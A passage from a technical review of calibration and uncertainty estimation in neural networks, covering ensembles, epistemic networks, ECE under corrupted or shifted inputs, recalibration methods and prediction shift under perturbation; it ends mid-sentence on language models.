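| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
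| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

ECE, for which lower is better, hardly differs between the methods, and it is highest for the three with the best joint predictions. An ordinary ensemble is barely better than a single network at joint prediction. Adding prior functions to the ensemble cuts its excess loss by a quarter. A prior function is a random network that is never trained, and each member of the ensemble adds a different one to its output. Training cancels the differences where there are data, but elsewhere the members continue to disagree. Langevin sampling, which draws networks approximately from the Bayesian posterior, did best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

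To test whether this matters for decisions, Osband and colleagues used each method to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. At each step, the program drew one model from the second-order predictor and took the action that was best under that model. After 50,000 steps, the total reward lost correlated strongly with joint loss on the testbed, but not significantly with loss on single inputs. The ranking of methods by joint loss changed little when the problems came from networks with other widths or activation functions.

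In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical reason. A simple case of their argument is a bet on two tosses of the trick coin, in which a gambler calls both tosses in advance and wins if exactly one call is right. Calling one head and one tail always wins. A gambler who treats the tosses as independent has perfect probabilities for each single toss but gives every pair of calls a 50% chance of winning. This gambler therefore picks a pair at random and wins half the time.

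They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the joint prediction's expected log loss is within d nats of the best achievable, the resulting decisions lose at most √(2d) in expected reward. This condition is demanding, since guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires d to be at most 0.005 nats.

### Choosing inputs whose labels are related

Two randomly chosen photographs are usually unrelated, so their labels are nearly independent and joint log loss adds little information beyond ordinary log loss. Larger groups would help, but the computation grows exponentially with group size. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) instead proposes *dyadic sampling*, which picks two inputs at random and fills a group of ten by drawing repeatedly from those two. In the paper's experiments, results on the testbed predicted the quality of joint predictions on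 real data well.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* uses this method on ImageNet to test the epinet, the small add-on network with a random input. Adding an epinet to a ResNet barely changed its classification error or log loss on single images. But the combined model's joint log loss was far lower than that of an ensemble of 100 networks, even though it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar.

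Osband and colleagues point out that when images are repeated, a model could score well just by recognising exact copies. They therefore reran the ImageNet test with each copy randomly cropped and flipped. All the losses rose, but the epinet kept its large lead.

A less obvious problem is that every copy of an image carries the same label. If one doctor happened to mark an ambiguous X-ray "cast" and the image is copied ten times, all ten labels agree. An ensemble whose members predict 0 and 1 then has a joint log loss of 0.69, while one whose members all predict 0.5 has a joint log loss of 6.93. Ten separate doctors would have disagreed, and the second ensemble would have been right. With copied labels, a model therefore scores better if it represents all uncertainty as ignorance.

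This probably does little harm on ImageNet, because people nearly always give the same image the same label. It would matter much more in medicine. It may also help explain why, in the tests with repeated labels, the epinet did worse than an ensemble on the standard CIFAR-10H task but better on the harder version.

### Errors that all the members share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection to using spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They divide a model's expected loss into three parts:

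$$\text{expected loss} = \text{aleatoric uncertainty} + \text{bias} + \text{variance}$$

Variance is how much predictions differ between training runs that each use a new training set and new random settings. Bias is the distance between the average of those predictions and the truth. Both reflect ignorance, since a better model or more data could reduce them. But the spread of an ensemble can only show variance, because if every member makes the same mistake, their predictions don't differ.

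Bias missing from the epistemic estimate can end up in the noise estimate instead. Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with networks that predict a number and the variance of its noise. Where the true curve wiggled rapidly and had almost no noise, the ensemble predicted a smooth line through it. The members agreed closely, so the epistemic estimate was low, and their noise estimates included the wiggles. If the true value is 1 with no noise and every member predicts 0.5, the noise variance that best fits the data is 0.25. A user would wrongly conclude that more data cannot help.

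They add that the spread usually misses part of the variance as well. The members of a typical ensemble start from different random weights but learn from the same data. If that dataset happens to contain too few positive cases, all the members will underestimate the risk.

Hoarau replies that the two positions are complementary. Bias may make it impossible to estimate epistemic uncertainty globally, but we can still trust a second-order model locally if it is epistemically calibrated. This reply depends on using a different target. Jiménez and colleagues compare a prediction with the true probability for that input, whereas epistemic calibration compares it with the average true probability over all inputs that have the same output. When every member gives the clear X-rays 0.5, each prediction is off by 0.5 and the spread is zero, yet the ensemble is epistemically calibrated. Knowing that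 such a model is right on average is useful, but it doesn't answer the objection that the spread omits bias.

The objection has limits. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no second-order method can include bias, because none has access to the true probabilities. But repeated labels provide indirect access to them, which is why the pair model of Johnson and colleagues could estimate a high variance where it underfitted. With single labels, the feature search of Perez-Lebel and colleagues can still detect a bias that all the members share, as long as the features contain some trace of it.

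## What happens to calibration when inputs are corrupted

Evaluators who use the tests described so far assume that a model will receive inputs like those in the test set. In practice, lenses get dirty, patients cough during recordings, and clouds block a satellite's view of the ground. Calibration error is defined for one distribution of inputs, so a model's probabilities can be reliable on clean inputs and badly wrong on corrupted ones. Noise can change both how often the model gives each confidence and how often predictions with that confidence are right. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) likewise treats calibration as a property of a model on a whole data distribution.

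A classifier's ECE and MCE on clean data put no limit on their values under noise. Suppose a classifier gets every clean photograph right and every noisy photograph wrong, always with a confidence of 1. Its ECE and MCE are 0 on the clean photographs and 1, the largest possible value, on the noisy ones. The clean values would still be 0 if the classifier got every noisy photograph right. An evaluator can't infer calibration under noise from clean data without assuming something about how the classifier handles noise, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

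### Pooling clean and noisy inputs

Adding noisy inputs to the test set does not help if the evaluator computes a single ECE for everything. Suppose half the inputs are clean and half are noisy, and the model gives all of them a confidence of 0.8:

| Inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Noisy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Pooled | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model is underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on noisy ones, and how far the two errors cancel depends on the share of noisy inputs. If that share is w, the accuracy is 0.9 − 0.2w and the ECE is |0.1 − 0.2w|. The same model in a camera system would have an ECE of 0.08 in a month when 10% of images were foggy, 0 when 50% were, and 0.08 again when 90% were.

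Pooling can only hide errors, never add them. In each bin, the pooled gap is a weighted average of the two signed gaps, and the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. With the same bins throughout,

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \le (1-w)\,\text{ECE}_{\text{clean}} + w\,\text{ECE}_{\text{noisy}}$$

For the same reason, the pooled MCE never exceeds the larger of the two separate values. The example shows grouping loss, since the two groups' accuracies have a variance of 0.01. Recalibrating on the pooled data would not help either. With two classes, temperature scaling would leave every probability at 0.8, because that already matches the average accuracy.

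### The usual test

Evaluators therefore need a separate value for each kind of noise. The best-known test sets for this are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They consist of ordinary test images with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions such as compression, each at five levels of severity. The usual procedure is:

1. Train the model on clean images, and fit any recalibration on clean held-out images.
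2. Apply one corruption at one severity to every test image, and keep the original labels.
3. Compute accuracy and ECE on the altered test set.
4. Repeat this for every combination of corruption and severity, then plot ECE against severity or report an average.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, note that CIFAR-10-C changes the images but keeps the task and the set of labels fixed, and say they did not check whether the relation between image and label also stays the same. This relation probably changes under heavy corruption. A photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" even when it is so blurred that it could just as easily show a cat, so the true probability of "dog" is lower given the blurred image than given the sharp one. A well-calibrated model should therefore become less confident as the blur grows. If its mean confidence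 stays at 0.95 while its accuracy falls to 0.60, its ECE is at least 0.35.

An early study of this kind was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019). According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026), the study found that temperature scaling worked on data like the training data but often failed under even moderate shift.

### Recalibration, training and ensembles under real shifts

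Results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to the changes that occur when models are in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore tested real changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and compared each model's calibration on data like its training data with its calibration on data from other sources, such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife photographs from new places. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images.

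The most effective recalibration method for single models was also one of the simplest. It adds pictures of unrelated textures, such as fabric or bark, to the usual calibration set of familiar images, about one texture for every ten images. It labels each texture with equal probabilities for all classes, then fits a temperature to the combined set. This worked about as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, and it helped even on medical images, which look nothing like the textures.

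On five of the eight tasks, calibration improved on shifted data but worsened on familiar data. This is hard to avoid with a single temperature, because the textures raise it and so lower confidence on every input. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to all inputs, and is right on 90% of familiar inputs and 70% of shifted ones. Lowering its confidence to 0.8 cuts the calibration error on shifted inputs from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises it on familiar ones from 0 to 0.1. The model still gives both kinds of input the same confidence, although it is less accurate on the shifted ones.

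Changes to training had a similar effect. *Label smoothing* lowers the true class's target probability slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all classes. *Entropy regularisation* penalises very confident predictions. Among models trained from random weights and not recalibrated, those that used both techniques had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique alone was as consistent. After recalibration, however, Roschewitz and colleagues found no training method that consistently beat the ordinary one, so a developer who can recalibrate gains little from changing the training.

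Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their members, whatever the recalibration method. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one to the average, but on five tasks it gave a higher ECE on familiar data. This is probably because averaging calibrated models tends to produce underconfidence, as described earlier, which offsets some of the overconfidence caused by shift. The ensembles' existing underconfidence would also explain why adding textures to the calibration set helped single models but often hurt ensembles.

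Starting from a foundation model improved calibration under shift with every recalibration method, and ensembles of these models gave the best results overall. A comparison of networks of different sizes suggested that the improvement came from pretraining rather than size.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues applied the corruption test to satellite and aerial images, where calibration had received almost no attention. Among 152 papers on geospatial models, they found none that reported an ECE, a reliability diagram or a Brier score. They took 16 *encoders*, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple linear classifier on the features of each. Eight of the encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random features as a baseline. The corruptions were simulated cloud,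 sensor noise and motion blur at five severities. The table gives the mean ECE over four classification datasets, without recalibration:

| Corruption | Encoders trained on | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite or aerial images | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Cloud | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | Satellite or aerial images | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
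| Sensor noise | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite or aerial images | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Motion blur | Ordinary photographs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. Mean accuracy over the 16 encoders fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at cloud severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5, while confidence fell much less.

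ECE on clean images hardly predicted which encoders would be well calibrated under cloud. Kendall's τ between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 was 0.07, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had the two highest ECEs on clean images, 0.064 and 0.062. At cloud severity 3, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE of all 16 encoders, 0.09, and Prithvi had the second highest, 0.59.

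The encoders trained on satellite and aerial images were as accurate and well calibrated on clean data as the others, but became more overconfident under every corruption. On average, their features also changed less when the image was corrupted, and their confidence depended less on how much the features changed. This may explain the overconfidence, since the classifier cannot become less confident if the features it receives barely change. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the two groups also differed in architecture and training method. Panopticon, one of the satellite and aerial encoders, also had stable features but had the smallest share of confident errors on images whose features changed most.

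None of the three remedies that Lehmann and colleagues tried restored calibration. They fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images per dataset, and at cloud severity 3 it changed the mean ECE of the satellite and aerial group only from 0.400 to 0.403. But the change for individual encoders ranged from a reduction of 0.066 to an increase of 0.043.

Ensembles of five linear classifiers did somewhat better. At the highest cloud severity, they lowered one encoder's ECE by 0.18 but raised Prithvi's by 0.03. All five members used the same features, so they could not disagree about information that the encoder had lost. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108, which is a serious drawback for a system that mostly processes cloud-free images.

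### Heart sounds and stated noise levels

The choice between dropout and ensembles also depends on the model. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, added four types of noise to heart recordings and tested two systems that detect murmurs. One was HMS-Net, a convolutional network, and the other was a recurrent network called BiLSTM. Averaged over all noise types and severities, the results were:

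| System | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| HMS-Net | 0.328 | 0.314 |
| BiLSTM | 0.210 | 0.222 |

The methods ranked in the same order for each system at every noise type and severity, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the differences between methods are small compared with the calibration errors. ECE is above 0.2 with every method, so neither system's probabilities are fit for clinical use under this noise.

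Some sensors can estimate their own noise, so a network could take that estimate as an input. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) tests networks with two inputs, the data and its noise level. The networks were trained on small pictures of clothing with a noise level of 0.1 and tested at levels from 0 to 0.3. A network that uses the second input properly should become less confident as the stated noise rises. This happened with ensembles and with Flipout, a method for training Bayesian neural networks, but confidence barely changed with Dropout and most of the other methods.

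The ECE results for these networks were inconclusive, possibly in part because of the experiment's design. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich passed the original picture to the first input and varied only the second. If accuracy stays the same because the picture is still clean, a network that sensibly lowers its confidence becomes underconfident, and its ECE can rise.

They also trained networks on several noise levels at once, using a toy problem with two interlocking half circles of points. Most of these networks were better calibrated at high noise levels, but they learned to ignore the second input and were confident at every level. This is expected if the second input doesn't help predict the label during training. The lower ECE would mislead a user who wants a warning when a sensor fails.

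### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

If a clean image and a noisy one have the same logits, temperature scaling gives them the same confidence at any temperature, even if the model is more likely to be right about one than the other.

Suppose a network's raw scores for two classes always differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98. The network is right on 90% of clean images and 60% of noisy ones.

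| Temperature fitted on | T | Confidence | Error on clean images | Error on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Clean images | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy images | 9.9 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| An equal mix | 3.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Fitting on clean images helps a little here because the network was already overconfident. Fitting on the mix of clean and corrupted images gives a pooled ECE of zero, but confidence differs from accuracy by 0.15 in each group.

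If a network is *under*confident on clean images, the temperature fitted to them is below 1. Scaling by it raises confidence on all images, which worsens calibration on noisy images where confidence was already too high. This is probably what happened to Swin-Tiny, whose ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.09 before temperature scaling and rose by 0.07 after it.

Decker and colleagues study methods that explain a prediction by hiding parts of the input and observing how the output changes. These methods only work if the model's probabilities for partly hidden inputs are reliable. They tested tabular and image models using a calibration error based on log loss. In 9 of the 16 cases, each pairing a model with a dataset or a type of perturbation, a temperature fitted on unperturbed data raised the largest error over all perturbation levels. For a vision transformer with parts of the image set to zero,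 that error rose from 0.262 to 0.306.

### Letting the temperature depend on the input

Recalibration can do better if it accounts for how corrupted an input is. Decker and colleagues hide different shares of the input in labelled validation examples, fit a separate temperature for each share, and use the matching temperature at prediction time. This reduced the largest error from 0.262 to 0.008 for the vision transformer and from 0.418 to 0.013 for a ResNet-50. A single temperature fitted to clean data gave 0.181 for the ResNet-50. A few hundred validation examples were enough for most of the gain.

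These results are about as good as could be hoped for, but the setting is unusually favourable because software hides parts of the input, so the exact amount hidden is known. A car's camera has no such measurement of how thick the fog is. The method also needs labelled examples with the same kind of perturbation. Interpolating from a few levels would be risky, because calibration error does not always grow with the perturbation. The ResNet-50, for example, was worst calibrated at low levels.

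*Density-aware* recalibration avoids the need to know the level. It estimates how familiar an input looks from the network's internal features and adjusts the temperature accordingly. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, apply it to systems that detect cars, pedestrians and other objects in three dimensions. They fit a model of the density of features from correctly detected training objects. If d is the log density of a new object's features, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the calibration set, the temperature is

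$$T(d) = T\,\bigl[1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,d)\bigr]$$

The constant s sets how strongly the temperature depends on density. With a negative s, an unfamiliar object gets a higher temperature and so a less extreme confidence. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature stays between (1 − γ)T and (1 + γ)T, even for very strange inputs.

The method fits T and s on clean data, so it needs no labelled corrupted examples. Instead, it extrapolates, on the assumption that any overconfidence about slightly unusual objects in clear weather will follow the same pattern in snow.

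The test used ten corruptions of camera and lidar data at three severities. The error here is a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object, averaged over classes. Isotonic regression, the recalibration method described earlier, fits a non-decreasing curve.

| Detector | Recalibration | Without density | With density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 0.130 | – |
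| Camera | Temperature scaling, by class | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Camera | Isotonic regression, by class | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| Lidar | None | 0.225 | – |
| Lidar | Isotonic regression, all classes together | 0.157 | 0.100 |
| Lidar | Isotonic regression, by class | 0.071 | 0.069 |

Density reduced the error in every row, but only one of the gains is large, and fitting a separate curve for each class helped more than density did. Even the best version for the camera detector had an error of 0.072 under corruption, compared with 0.030 on clean data. Roschewitz and colleagues also found mixed results for an earlier density-based method. It helped substantially on mammograms, made some recalibration methods worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks. This may be partly because density measures how unusual an input is rather than how likely the model is to be wrong, and an unusual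 input, such as a bright photograph, can still be easy to classify.

### Is ECE on corrupted data enough?

Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from calibration errors measured on corrupted or shifted data. One could therefore reasonably argue that ECE is a good measure of robustness if evaluators compute it on such data.

The reply is partly right. ECE on cloudy images directly estimates how far confidence departs from accuracy under that cloud, and it reveals failures that clean data cannot. Clay, one of the encoders trained on satellite images, had an ECE of 0.025 on clean images and 0.83 under moderate sensor noise, so its probabilities can't be trusted on images with that noise. A developer who knows what kind of noise to expect should run this test.

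But the result applies only to the corruptions tested. Swin-Tiny was the best-calibrated encoder under moderate cloud but only average under motion blur, where its error was 0.09 and ViT-L/16's was 0.04. Lehmann and colleagues did not test rotation or changes of scale. They also tuned cloud opacity separately for each dataset, so a severity level is not a fixed physical quantity.

Measuring ECE on corrupted images also requires labels. In a benchmark, these already exist because someone labelled each image before a program corrupted it. When a real cloud hides a field, an operator has to find out what is growing there some other way, perhaps from an image taken on a clear day. The operator therefore can't compute ECE on new images in time to decide whether to trust the model's predictions for them.

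Averaging over corruptions brings back the problem of pooling in a milder form. An average of separate ECEs does not let over- and underconfidence cancel between conditions, but it can still make very different models look alike. ViT-L/16 and another encoder, ConvNeXt-L, both have a mean ECE of about 0.22 over the 15 combinations of corruption and severity:

| | ViT-L/16 | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
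| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Sensor noise, severity 4 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Motion blur, severity 4 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

ConvNeXt-L is the better choice for an operator with an ageing sensor, and ViT-L/16 for one in a cloudy region. The average also depends on how many corruptions of each kind the benchmark includes. Adding a second type of sensor noise would put ConvNeXt-L ahead on average.

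Even the ECE for one corruption at one severity is an average over images. At the lowest cloud severity, clouds cover about 20% of the pixels. In some images they hide the feature that identifies the scene, and in others they cover an empty corner, so overconfidence on some images can still cancel underconfidence on others. ECE also does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, on either corrupted or clean data.

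Finally, evaluators compute ECE on the corrupted images without matching them to their clean versions. A model could have the same ECE on both sets even if the noise changed its predicted probability for every image.

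## How far a single prediction moves when its input is perturbed

To find out whether noise changed a prediction, an evaluator has to compare a model's outputs for the clean and noisy versions of the same input. The difference between them is the *prediction shift*. Let f(x) be the class probabilities for an input x, δ a disturbance, and d a distance between two sets of probabilities. The shift can be an average over random noise or the largest value for any disturbance up to size ε:

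$$\text{mean shift}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\bigl[d\bigl(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \text{worst shift}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} d\bigl(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

A common choice for d is *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, it equals the absolute change in either class's probability. Neither version of the shift needs labels.

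Accuracy and calibration error on noisy inputs do not depend on what the model predicted on the clean inputs. If noise switches a prediction from one wrong class to another at the same confidence, both measures stay the same.

### Two models with the same calibration errors

Suppose photographs fall into two equally large groups, A and B, and two models are perfectly calibrated on both. On clean photographs, each has a confidence of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Noise changes nothing for the steady model, but it swaps the two groups' confidences and accuracies for the other. In this table, each number is both the confidence and the accuracy:

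| | A, clean | A, noisy | B, clean | B, noisy | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Swapping model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

ECE and MCE are zero for both models on clean photographs, on noisy ones and on the two sets pooled. Both models also have 75% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.165 for their confidences on all three, so these metrics don't distinguish them either.

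Such a swap is possible. Suppose shape identifies the class of 90% of the photographs in group A and 60% in group B, while texture identifies 60% in A and 90% in B. Suppose also that the noise leaves both cues intact. The steady model always relies on shape, while the swapping model relies on shape in clean photographs and texture in noisy ones. If there are two classes and the two cues err independently given the label, 42% of the swapping model's predictions also change class, and its predictions shift by an average of 0.38 in total variation.

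Expected and maximum calibration error do not depend on which noisy prediction came from which clean one, so they stay the same if noise makes two predictions swap both confidence and correctness. The separate distributions of clean and noisy confidences give only a lower limit on the average shift. If mean confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the average absolute change must be at least 0.2, but individual confidences can shift a lot even if the mean stays the same.

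The two models are equally good on average for someone who acts once on each photograph, using only the stated confidence. But with the swapping model, a doctor who scans the same patient twice would see the stated risk jump for no medical reason, and anyone who can choose which photograph to submit can choose the answer. The shift also reveals a flaw in the swapping model. Noise cannot add information about the label, so if accuracy in group B rises from 60% to 90%, the model must have ignored information in the clean photographs. The steady model ignores the same information, but adding noise doesn't reveal this because its predictions stay the same.

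### When a prediction should move

The classifier that always reports the base rate has an ECE of zero and a shift of zero under any noise. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which someone replaces the confidence of every prediction with the model's overall accuracy. ECE falls to zero and accuracy stays the same, but the confidences no longer show which predictions are doubtful. They also do not change under noise, even when the noise makes most predictions wrong.

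The right target is the true probability of each label *given the noisy input*. Let q(x) be the true probability of a class for a clean input x, and suppose the noise depends on the label only through x. For a noisy input x̃, the target is then

$$\tilde q(\tilde x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[q(X) \mid \tilde X = \tilde x\bigr]$$

This is the average of the clean probabilities over all the clean inputs that could have produced x̃. In the earlier example, a photograph of a dog becomes blurred. If 70% of the clear photographs that could have produced the blurred one show a dog and 30% show a cat, the right probability of "dog" falls from 1 to 0.7.

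| Model | P(dog), clean | P(dog), blurred | Shift | Error on the blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right probabilities | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ignores the blur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Overreacts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always gives the base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two models whose predictions do not shift are both wrong about the blurred photograph. If a model gives the correct probabilities, noise cannot raise its mean confidence, because when several sets of class probabilities are averaged, the highest probability in the result is at most the average of the highest probabilities in each set. The correct confidence for a single input can still rise, for example when blur hides a misleading detail.

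Repeated labels can help test a model against this target, but if two annotators labelled the clear photograph, the measured error is too high on average. Multiplying the model's errors on their labels, as described earlier, then measures the squared distance from q(x) rather than q̃(x̃), so a model that rightly becomes less confident seems to have an error. The average excess is the variance of q(X) given the noisy input. It is the same for every model, so the method can still rank models.

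Tests on real images confirm that stable predictions can be wrong. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild disturbances to retinal scans. A ResNet-18 kept its predicted class for 91% of the altered copies but classified only 63% of the scans correctly. The 91% is slightly inflated because one disturbance, a two-degree rotation, left these tiny images unchanged. One reason for the low accuracy was that drusen, one of the diseases, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The model recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as any others.

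*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) reports a similar effect in a system where a small network passes an image to a larger one whenever its own confidence is below 0.7. As CIFAR-10 images gradually deteriorated over 30 frames, the predicted class changed up to 67% less often from frame to frame, but accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The small network passed on 34% to 39% of images instead of about 50%, so the system relied more on the weaker network.

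### Comparing the clean and altered outputs

Kalita and Singh's disturbances are rotation, brightness, contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. For each image they record two quantities over the K = 6 altered copies:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y^{(k)} = \hat y\bigr], \qquad D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|c - c^{(k)}\bigr|$$

S is the share of perturbed copies that keep the predicted class ŷ, and D is the mean change in the confidence c. The consistency score is the average of S and 1 − D. A change from "cat" at 0.8 to "dog" at 0.8 adds nothing to D, although the total variation distance between the two predictions is at least 0.6.

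They tested whether the consistency score can identify which predictions on clean inputs are wrong. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 16 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.819, but ordinary confidence reached 0.876 and needed one run of the network instead of seven. Replacing D with total variation raised the consistency score's AUROC only to 0.828.

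The reason lies in the *margin*, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. For the predicted class to change, another logit must overtake the highest one, so the two must together move by at least the margin. If Δ is the vector of changes in the logits, it follows that

$$\text{margin} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

The clean output already contains the margin, so stability can add information about errors only if the change Δ is larger for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same clean logits. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of Δ identified wrong predictions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

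This is evidence against using stability to find errors on clean images, but the shift can still be useful as a measure of robustness, which is a different property. Stability did help find errors when the images were already noisy and the networks' confidence was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful disturbance, probably because it removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. But a detector that combined consistency with confidence gained almost nothing on noisy images (0.002) if it had been trained only on other kinds of corruption.

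Comparing predictions before and after a perturbation can also miss miscalibration that ECE would reveal. Kalita and Singh stopped training one network's last layer after 50 steps. The network was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of only 0.26, so its ECE was at least 0.53. Yet its consistency score was 0.945, close to the fully trained version's 0.955.

The inequality can also be used to certify that mild disturbances probably won't change a prediction. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, Kalita and Singh computed √2 times the largest change in the logits over the six disturbances, then took roughly the 95th percentile of these values as a threshold. If a new image comes from the same distribution, the probability that its margin exceeds the threshold and some disturbance still changes its class is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the actual rate never exceeded 0.3%. The rule certified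 23% of images on average, but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. It certified fewer than 1% of corrupted images, where users would most want the guarantee.

### Turning agreement into a probability

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, go further and use agreement among altered copies as the confidence itself. With T copies x̃₁ to x̃_T, the new probability of class k is

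$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(\tilde x_t) = k\bigr]$$

Under this definition, a model is perfectly calibrated if its stated probabilities equal the shares of perturbed copies of the input that it assigns to each class, for a suitable choice of copies. This differs from calibration in the usual sense. Suppose 70% of the inputs in some region are positive, whatever their exact position. The best classifier predicts "positive" throughout the region, so it assigns all the copies to that class, giving a probability of 1 when the correct probability is 0.7. Agreement among the copies measures how far an input is from the point where the predicted class changes, relative to the strength of the noise.

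Agreement nonetheless did well in a test with known true probabilities, where two classes formed overlapping clouds of points. Its average error was 0.3%, compared with 0.57% for the best estimate from inputs with similar confidence. But this case is unusually favourable. For two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and size, the true probability is a logistic function of the distance from the dividing line, while agreement under bell-shaped noise is a cumulative normal function of the same distance. With the right noise strength, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01, but such a match isn't guaranteed for photographs.

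As a way to lower ECE, the method works well:

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature scaling | Consistency calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 5.71% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.61% | 3.61% | 1.66% |

Tao and colleagues chose the noise strength that gave the lowest ECE on held-out data, so a low ECE on similar test data is not independent evidence that agreement measures uncertainty. When they altered the images too strongly, ECE rose sharply and accuracy fell. Log loss was also higher than with the other methods, which they attribute to lower confidence in correct predictions. Counting votes probably also contributes, because a class with no votes gets a probability of zero.

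For the results in the table, Tao and colleagues saved computation by adding the noise to the logits instead of the images. Two photographs with the same logits therefore get the same confidence, even if a little fog would change the prediction for only one of them. In this form, the method is another way to recalibrate outputs for unaltered images and provides no information about how far a prediction moves when the image is perturbed.

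### Comparing sensitivity with stated uncertainty

A large shift is less worrying if the model was already unsure. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, build this idea into a score for language models. They alter a question by paraphrasing it, swapping synonyms or changing the punctuation, and compute

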